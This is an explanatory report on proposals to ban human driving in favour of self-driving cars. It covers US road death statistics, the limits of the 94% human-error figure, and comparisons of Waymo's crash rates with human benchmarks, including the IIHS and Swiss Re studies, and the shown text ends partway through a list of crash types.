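# Roads with only self-driving cars: deaths, congestion and the debate over restricting human driving

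## What a self-driving-only road would be

A self-driving-only road is a public road, or a whole network of roads, where the law bans cars driven by people. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers could still use it. No country has such a rule for its road network, but Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said in 2015 that lawmakers might one day outlaw human driving as too dangerous.

The case for the rule is that it could save lives and reduce congestion. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, the law professor Smith (2026) told a Senate committee that roughly a hundred people die on American roads every day. If self-driving cars crash less often than people do, replacing human drivers should save lives. Computers may also be able to follow the car ahead more closely than people can and brake less erratically, in which case the same road could carry more cars with less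 delay.

### Versions of the proposal

The mildest version reserves particular places for self-driving cars, such as one lane of a motorway or the centre of a city. People could still drive everywhere else. Bus lanes and car-free streets work in much the same way. But a reserved lane usually takes space from other traffic, and it would be nearly empty while self-driving cars are rare.

Ending the sale of new human-driven cars, by contrast, would change the fleet without restricting current drivers. It would also be slow. The average vehicle in the United States is more than twelve years old, and the figure is rising, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Smith and Wansley. Roads would therefore stay mixed for many years after the last sale. Kits that convert existing cars to drive themselves, a possibility Smith and Wansley raise, could shorten the wait if they can be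 made to work. A sales ban would also have to deal with cars that have both a steering wheel and a full self-driving system, since their owners could still choose to drive.

The strictest version would ban human driving on all public roads, including for people who already own a working car and on roads where no self-driving car operates today. Private land and race tracks would presumably stay open to drivers. The ban would probably still need exceptions. Smith wants emergency crews to be able to operate a driverless car directly, with suitable safeguards, because a car may stop where it should move. He cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals failed and cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American operator, added to the gridlock because its remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. Only a couple of thousand driverless cars were running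 in the city at the time, whereas a country that had banned human driving would have to plan for the same failure with all of its cars.

### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives and must always watch the road. The car may warn the driver, brake or keep to its lane, and at Level 2 it steers and controls its speed at the same time. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and alerts the person to take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 car does all the driving within an approved area and brings itself to a safe stop if it cannot continue. A Level 5 car could do the same anywhere a person can drive.

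Only Levels 4 and 5 matter for a ban on human driving. A car that needs a supervisor still depends on human attention, and lapses of attention are a large part of what the ban is meant to remove. Smith describes a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. The software was steering, but the car still depended on its human driver. Responsibility also differs, because Smith treats the company that develops and deploys a self-driving car as its driver, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car is the person behind the wheel.

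A Level 4 service can still rely on human staff. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about four times per hundred rides.

### Deployment in late 2026

Nearly all self-driving cars on public roads are robotaxis, which passengers hire by the trip. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It was serving 15 American cities and planned to add 15 more, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

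The number of trips is less certain. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March, double the level of a year before. The most recent figure, which the investment research firm Sacra (2026) dates to 4 November, is still "more than 500,000". That is well below the million a week that Waymo's co-chief executive forecast for the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). California's regulator publishes firmer numbers. Hubbard's analysis of them puts Waymo's rides in that state at a record of about 357,000 a week in September. That was 50% above the previous September but only about 8% above the spring peak, so growth there has slowed.

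Other American operators are much smaller. In August 2026 Waymo was the only company that could charge for driverless rides in California, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy. Amazon's Zoox had just begun charging for rides in Las Vegas, and its rides in San Francisco were still free. Tesla was preparing to launch the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with an employee in the driver's seat, so those cars are human-driven.

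China has driverless services in several cities. The internet company Baidu runs the best known, Apollo Go, and reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Baidu has since expanded abroad. The Road to Autonomy lists a paid Baidu service in Dubai that has no supervising driver and that passengers book through Uber.

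Europe is behind both. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet opened on the continent, and that London could be the first city to have one. For now, London has tests and a supervised service. Waymo had 100 cars there by June, with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, according to a London Assembly background paper (2026). *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Baidu and the British company Wayve are also testing in the city.

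Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. London's transport authority had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly. A licensed driver sits in each car, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible even while the software drives. The companies chose the older licence for private hire cars, which requires a driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Britain has also had a permit scheme since May that allows trials with nobody at the wheel, but no operator in London had completed its first stage when the service launched.

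Driverless cars account for a tiny part of road travel. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or about 200 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%, or one mile in every 16,000. DiMauro reports that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each covered as many miles as today's cars do, Waymo's share would rise to about 0.03%. Waymo's mileage would have to double thirteen times from today's level to reach half of all American driving.

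Nobody has yet observed a road network where most cars drive themselves, let alone all of them. Claims about such a network are projections from the crash record of a small fleet or from traffic models and simulations.

### Deaths, miles and delay

The number of road deaths is the product of two quantities:

deaths = miles travelled × deaths per mile

Claims that self-driving cars are safer nearly always refer to deaths or crashes per mile, but there are reasons to expect total miles travelled to rise. Smith and Wansley warn that reducing the money and time that travel takes may lead to more sprawl and more car travel, and that robotaxis will draw passengers from walking, cycling and public transport as well as from private cars.

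If self-driving cars halved the death rate per mile and people then travelled 20% more, deaths would fall by 40%, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Travel would have to double to cancel the whole gain. If the death rate fell by four-fifths, travel would have to rise to five times its original level. The larger the safety improvement, the more travel would have to grow to cancel it.

Waymo's California figures illustrate the arithmetic, though with collisions instead of deaths. Hubbard reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the company's miles rose by 18% and its collisions fell from 291 to 201. Collisions per mile fell by about 41%, but total collisions fell by only 31% because the cars drove more. A single quarter is weak evidence about safety, and the regulator counts any contact, however slight.

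Delay follows another rule. It depends on the volume of traffic relative to the capacity of the road, meaning the greatest number of vehicles per hour that a lane or junction can carry. Traffic planners have long used a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads as a rough approximation:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (volume ÷ capacity)⁴)

Because the formula raises the ratio of traffic to capacity to the fourth power, small changes in that ratio can change delay a lot. On a road that is exactly full, the formula gives a trip 15% longer than on an empty road. If self-driving cars raised the road's capacity by 20% and traffic stayed the same, the delay would fall by about half. If traffic also grew by 20%, the delay would be the same as before. If traffic grew by 30%, the delay would be 38% longer than before, despite the added capacity.

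Traffic can also grow without people taking more trips. In the quarter when Waymo's California miles rose by 18%, its rides fell by 3%. The cars covered 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard offers several possible explanations, including that the fleet had grown faster than demand and that cars were moving into position for new service areas, so the share may fall again. O'Malley thinks the critics are wrong to assume that robotaxis will make congestion worse.

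A city that replaced its human-driven cars with self-driving ones might therefore have far fewer deaths but longer traffic queues, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

### Adding self-driving cars and removing human drivers

Much of the argument for self-driving cars supports having more of them, which does not by itself justify banning human driving. O'Malley, for example, argues in his essay that Britain should speed up adoption, citing Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes and the 1,538 people who died on the roads of Great Britain in 2025. He may well be right, but a ban needs evidence about what removing the remaining human drivers would still achieve once many people had already switched.

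Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year when all its cars are human-driven. Suppose also that self-driving cars have one-fifth the death rate per mile, that total travel stays constant, and that each kind of car keeps the same death rate whatever else is on the road. When self-driving cars cover 90% of the miles, deaths fall to 28 a year, which is 72 lives saved. Banning human driving at that point would lower deaths to 20, saving 8 more lives a year.

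When human drivers cover only a tenth of the miles, they would account for 10 of the 28 remaining deaths. Switching that last tenth to self-driving cars would prevent 8 deaths, the same number as any other tenth in this simple model. It would prevent more if the remaining human drivers were unusually dangerous, and fewer if they were careful or drove mostly on empty roads.

The size of the gain also depends on how long people would have kept driving without a ban. If the last drivers were going to give up within a few years anyway, because insurance had become expensive or their children never learned to drive, a ban would only bring the same benefits sooner. It would save more lives if people would otherwise have kept driving for decades, but it would also take away something that more of them evidently wanted to keep.

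Traffic may not improve in the same direct proportion to the share of self-driving cars. A self-driving car that follows a human driver has to allow for sudden braking that it cannot predict, and a junction without signals, where computers agree on who goes next, may not work at all if one car in twenty has a human driver. Some of the gain in capacity could therefore come only once the last human drivers are gone. That part of the gain would support a ban in a way that the general safety record does not. A reserved lane could test the idea long before a national ban was feasible, since it would need only enough self-driving cars to fill it.

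## Road death figures and the role of human error

The argument for banning human driving starts with the number of people who now die on the roads. The official American count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. It includes people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. About 2.4 million more were hurt.

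Deaths have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths that year, a rate of 1.10. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of 0.99. The newest figures, published on 10 November, show 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. That rate is best compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025, since the rate is usually higher in the second half of a year.

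The improvement may be ending. Deaths fell by 5% in the first quarter of 2026 but by only 0.2% in the second (Shepardson, 2026, *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026*). The 5% figure implies that NHTSA has since lowered its first-quarter estimate slightly, to about 7,700.

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 44,525 | 3.35 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
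| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 16,750 | 1.02 |

A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death for every 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover that distance. Because deaths are so rare per mile, finding out whether a new kind of driver causes fewer of them takes a very large number of miles.

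Road deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by two-thirds since 1975, and humans drove nearly all of those miles. The number of deaths has fallen by only 18%, because Americans now drive about two and a half times as far in total.

The rate can also rise quickly, as it did between 2019 and 2021, when it went up by about a quarter. Experts told Shepardson that roads emptied during the pandemic, some drivers thought the police were less likely to ticket them, and more people drove after drinking or taking drugs at home. Cars and roads hardly changed in those two years, so most of the increase presumably came from behaviour and enforcement. Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers therefore depend on the year chosen, and the same robotaxi looks better against the drivers of 2021 than against those of 2025.

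The government has slightly overstated the recovery. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) refers to deaths at "record lows", but NHTSA's own table lists fewer deaths in 2014, 2015 and 2019.

### Why the National Safety Council counts more deaths

The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, publishes a second, higher set of totals. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12 for that period.

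Most of the difference comes from how the two organizations define a road death. The National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* explains that the Council counts anyone who dies within a year of the crash. NHTSA's 30-day limit leaves out 800 to 1,000 of those deaths annually. The Council also includes crashes away from public roads, in places such as car parks and driveways, which account for another 900 to 1,900. Together these differences add 1,700 to 2,900 deaths a year to the Council's count, which gives it a higher death rate over the same mileage.

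Both definitions are reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout. NHTSA's is better suited to assessing a ban on human driving on public roads, since the ban would not cover private driveways.

Early estimates can also differ because some counts are incomplete. In February, the National Safety Council's *NSC Projects 12% Decrease in U.S. Traffic Fatalities in 2025* (2026) reported a fall in deaths nearly twice as large as NHTSA's 6.7%. Part of the gap came from California, where the Council reported a fall of 40% and NHTSA estimates about 6%. The Council relies on monthly reports from state officials, and its *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* notes that these counts often grow as officials confirm deaths, so California's count was probably incomplete. The 40% fall should not be credited to robotaxis, even though Waymo provides most of its rides in California.

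### The United States and other countries

The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), released in July, puts the number of road deaths worldwide in 2025 at 1.16 million. Deaths per head of population have fallen by 21% since 2011, but the road safety charity iRAP (2026) points out that the number of deaths fell by only 9%.

The United States accounts for about 3% of the world's road deaths. Low- and middle-income countries account for 92%, though they have only around 60% of the world's vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Even if self-driving cars prevented every road death in rich countries, more than nine-tenths of those deaths would remain. More than half of the people killed on the roads worldwide are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or others without a car's protection. A study in *Lancet Public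 Health* found that the world's road death rate fell by more than 30% between 1990 and 2023, with little of the improvement in lower-income countries, according to AP's *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026).

The United States has a high road death rate for a rich country. In a statement on the 2024 figures, quoted in Transportation Today's *Traffic fatalities fell 3.8 percent in 2024*, federal officials conceded that the rate "remains high relative to many peer nations". Great Britain, which also counts deaths within 30 days of a crash, is a useful comparison. It had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, about 67 million people and roughly 335 billion vehicle miles of traffic.

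| | United States, 2025 | Great Britain, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | about 10.7 | about 2.3 |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 1.10 | about 0.46 |
| Vehicle miles per person | about 9,700 | about 5,000 |

The US road death rate is nearly five times Britain's per person and about 2.4 times Britain's per mile driven. The per-person gap is larger because the average American drives about twice as far as the average Briton.

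The differences within the United States are almost as large. NHTSA estimates that state death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island had only 37 deaths, so its rate varies a lot from year to year, but Massachusetts had 352 deaths and a rate of 0.57. If the whole country had matched Massachusetts' rate, about 19,000 people would have died in 2025 instead of 36,640. At the British rate, about 15,000 would have died.

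Britain and Massachusetts reached those rates with human drivers. Geography explains some of the advantage. Massachusetts is densely populated, much of its traffic is slow, and ambulances rarely have far to go. Wyoming could not copy those conditions, but roundabouts, median barriers, lower speed limits, speed cameras and enforcement of drink-driving laws can work in very different places. Wider seat belt use alone could save thousands of lives a year. About 91% of adults in front seats wear a belt, but among vehicle occupants who died in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 48% were not wearing one. NHTSA has long estimated that a belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45%. At that rate, belts would have saved more than 4,000 of the 9,758 people known to have died unbelted that year.

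Barriers and speed cameras weaken the case for a ban somewhat, because they prevent some of the same deaths without taking away anyone's right to drive. But these measures have been available for decades, and the American death rate was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2014. A supporter of self-driving cars can fairly reply that the realistic alternative is American roads as they are, since the country shows little sign of making them more like Britain's.

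### Who dies and how

Most of the figures here are for 2024 because alcohol data arrive late and are missing from the 2025 breakdown in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

Of the 39,254 people who died, 22,713 (58%) were in cars, SUVs, pickups or vans. Another 7,080 (18%) were pedestrians, 6,228 (16%) were motorcyclists and 1,103 (3%) were cyclists. The rest were mainly in trucks and buses. People outside an enclosed vehicle made up 38% of deaths, up from 20% in 1996. In 2025 deaths fell by about 8% among both pedestrians and motorcyclists but rose by 4% among cyclists.

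Each person falls into only one of those groups. The circumstances of the crashes overlap:

| Circumstance | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle left the road or crossed an edge or centre line | 18,348 | 47% |
| Rural road | 16,006 | 41% |
| Driver or rider over the 0.08 alcohol limit | 11,904 | 30% |
| Junction or driveway access | 11,764 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
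| Vehicle occupant not wearing a seat belt | 9,758 | 25% |
| Large truck involved | 5,340 | 14% |
| Distracted driver | 3,208 | 8% |
| Drowsy driver | 644 | 2% |

The rows add up to more than twice the number of people who died, because the same death can be counted in several. For example, a drunk driver who dies after speeding off a country road without a seat belt is counted in five. The figures for distraction and drowsiness are probably too low, since a driver can deny looking at a phone and no blood test detects tiredness.

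Of the 41,912 drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes, NHTSA found that 9,078 were over the alcohol limit, 7,439 were speeding and 9,771 were not wearing a belt. Some drivers did more than one of these, so 18,064 drivers, or 43%, did at least one. The other 57% did none of them, but that group includes drivers who were texting or half asleep as well as blameless people hit by a drunk driver. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 57% of fatal crashes involve only careful drivers.

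Drivers who take one risk often take others. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* reports that among drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes, half of those who were speeding wore no seat belt, compared with 21% of those who were not speeding. The speeding drivers were also more than twice as likely to be over the alcohol limit.

The average American death rate is higher than the rate for sober, attentive drivers. Leaving out every death in a crash with a drunk driver lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 120 million miles. The safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates the rate for unimpaired drivers at perhaps one death per 200 million miles, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). A self-driving car could therefore be safer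 than the average driver but no safer than the careful drivers whom a ban on human driving would also take off the road.

A ban on human-driven cars could also do more about some of these categories than others. It would deal most directly with drunk driving and speeding, provided that the software kept to the speed limit. Passengers could still leave their seat belts off in a self-driving car. Carmakers could design cars not to move until everyone had buckled up, but they could do this for cars with human drivers too.

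Nobody sells a self-driving motorcycle, so lawmakers restricting human driving would have to either ban motorcycles or let people keep riding them. Self-driving cars might stop turning across riders' paths, but they would not prevent crashes in which a rider takes a bend too fast. A quarter of the motorcycle riders in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit.

A rule for cars would also leave out trucks unless lawmakers extended it. Of the 5,340 people who died in crashes involving large trucks, 4,420 were outside the truck, most of them in other vehicles. Automating cars might prevent some of these crashes, but the trucks would still have human drivers.

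Automation looks more promising for preventing pedestrian deaths. About three-quarters of these deaths happened in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, and a car with laser and radar sensors does not need street lighting to detect a person. If someone steps out close in front of the car, though, whether it can stop in time depends as much on its speed as on who is driving.

Rural roads carry 31% of American traffic but have 41% of the deaths, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The death rate per 100 million vehicle miles was 1.56 on rural roads and 1.01 on urban ones. Cars leaving their lane or the road accounted for 63% of rural deaths and 36% of urban ones, while 72% of deaths at junctions were urban. Robotaxis have driven mainly in cities, and a good record at city junctions is only indirect evidence of how safely they would drive on an unlit two-lane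 road, where most deaths involve a car leaving its lane or the road.

### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

People who argue that self-driving cars would prevent nearly all crashes often say that human error causes 94% of them. The number comes from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency sent investigators to crash scenes, where they examined the vehicles and the road and interviewed drivers and witnesses. The results cover 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

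For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made a collision unavoidable, such as a car crossing the centre line. They recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for that event. This was often the last in a chain of failures. In a 2015 summary, NHTSA reported that the critical reason lay with a driver in 94% of crashes, with a vehicle in 2% and with the road or weather in 2%. It was unknown in the remaining 2%.

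Of the drivers' critical reasons, 41% were failures to notice something, for example through inattention. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as taking a bend too fast. Poor control of the car made up 11%, and in 7% the driver was not acting at all, usually because of sleep.

NHTSA warned in the same summary that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a dark road, drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car. Investigators could record only one critical reason, the most immediate one, so they would record inattention, even though a rumble strip might have alerted the driver and a median barrier might have stopped the car.

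Despite the warning, the Department of Transportation itself later used the 94% figure to promote automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, head of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major crashes, publicly urged the department to stop. She objected that the figure places all the responsibility on drivers and none on road designers, carmakers or regulators.

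Brookings also broadened the claim in July 2024 by applying the 94% figure to *deaths*. The survey sampled crashes in which an ambulance came and a car was towed, whether or not anyone died. It excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk driving is especially common. The share of deaths that result from a driver's mistake can't be determined from this survey, and might be higher or lower than 94%.

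The 94% figure for crashes does not measure the share that automation would prevent. People did all the driving in the survey, so the last thing to go wrong before a crash was usually something a person did. A similar survey of self-driving cars might well attribute most of the critical reasons to software, but that would not show that the cars were dangerous. To know how many crashes automation prevents, researchers need to know how often the software would fail in the same situations, which the survey did not measure.

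A Brookings essay argues that staying sober does not alone make a self-driving car a safe driver, since "Monkeys don’t get drunk either" and nobody would want one to drive. It also quotes Wansley, who expects self-driving cars to make errors that people would not. A survey of crashes with human drivers could not include those errors. It did include many bad decisions about speed and gaps in traffic, which a self-driving car would avoid only if its developers made it more cautious than the people it replaced.

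The 94% figure is also not an upper limit on the share of crashes that self-driving cars could prevent. A self-driving car might cope with a burst tyre or a patch of ice better than most people do, and so avoid some of the crashes that the investigators attributed to the vehicle or the road.

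## The crash record of driverless cars so far

The best evidence of how often self-driving cars crash is their own record, and nearly all of the usable data comes from Waymo, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car.

### How to compare driverless cars with human drivers

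The basic calculation is short:

reduction in crash rate = 1 − (driverless crashes ÷ driverless miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Most of the work goes into making the two crash counts comparable.

The data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021 under the Standing General Order. The rule covers much smaller bumps than most people would report. Until an amendment in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects, the impact changed the speed of everyone involved by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore leaves minor bumps out of its main comparison and counts crashes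 that injured someone, set off an airbag, or led police to record a serious injury or death.

The crash counts for human drivers come from state police records, and their mileage comes from official traffic estimates. Waymo limits this data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways because its own cars have driven few miles on them.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the human rate per driver. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would make human drivers look about 40% safer than they are.

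Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The resulting benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix may report a larger or smaller share of their crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those comparisons than they are.

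The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the number of miles Waymo's cars drive there. If people had five crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo did 80% of its driving downtown, the benchmark would be 4.4. Driving late at night is riskier, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the traffic data are annual averages.

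### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. At the benchmark rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
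| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end injury crash | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

The first three rows overlap with each other and with the rest. Their counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. They account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the human benchmark.

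Waymo's count of three serious crashes is so small that a few doubtful cases would matter. The company counts an injury as serious only if a police report classifies it that way, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which would still be very large.

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark. Cautious driving can keep a car from running into others, but it does less to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

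The overall injury figure also relies heavily on San Francisco. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates there and in Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles), but Waymo puts the human benchmark at 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would be expected to have had under these benchmarks, but only 30% of Waymo's miles. Leaving the city out would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 73%.

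*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method and reports earlier results covering 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of airbag crashes at junctions was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types studied. The later results are very close to these, even though Waymo has since driven almost four times as many miles as the paper covered.

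### The IIHS study

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published through IIHS in July 2026. The researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since nobody else measures its mileage, but they built their own human benchmark and made their own judgments about the crashes.

The team began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those that weren't crashes and those in which a person had been driving for some time. That left 736 they could assess.

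Three reviewers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted all of these as police-reportable. Of the 159, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

A simpler test, such as whether a car was towed, would have been misleading, because operators tow self-driving cars that can't start driving themselves again, even when the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from every American operator and found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did.

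Waymo's 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
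| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is very uncertain because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Two crashes in that distance would be consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. It is based on 25 crashes, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. But the human crash rate used for comparison is probably too low, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo drove almost entirely in the city itself. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error or a change in state reporting. Overstated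 mileage would make human drivers look safer than they are.

The IIHS result of 68% fewer crashes covers every crash worth reporting, including those that only dented a door, while Waymo's 95% covers only crashes that caused serious injury or death. For crashes with any injury, the results are nearly the same. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer, and Waymo reports 82% fewer.

That agreement is partly luck. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is about two and a half times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues use, because Waymo adds unreported crashes and adjusts for location. Teoh and colleagues do neither, but they also count fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars as Waymo does, because they exclude those that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Both the human rate and the Waymo rate are therefore lower in their analysis, by similar proportions.

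The gap between the benchmarks is much wider in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS's is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is presumably because Waymo's benchmark reflects the busy streets where it drives, while the IIHS's covers the whole region. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in the city therefore depends on its location adjustment being about right. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate there was about three-quarters lower, though that rate is based on only five crashes.

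### Insurance claims and who hit whom

Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These are liability claims, made by people who think the insured car was responsible, so they give a rough idea of blame, which crash counts do not measure.

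Because Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, the study also compared them with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. The study's main weakness is that Swiss Re conducted it jointly with Waymo.

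Crash reports tell a similar story about blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag:

- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.
- In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction.
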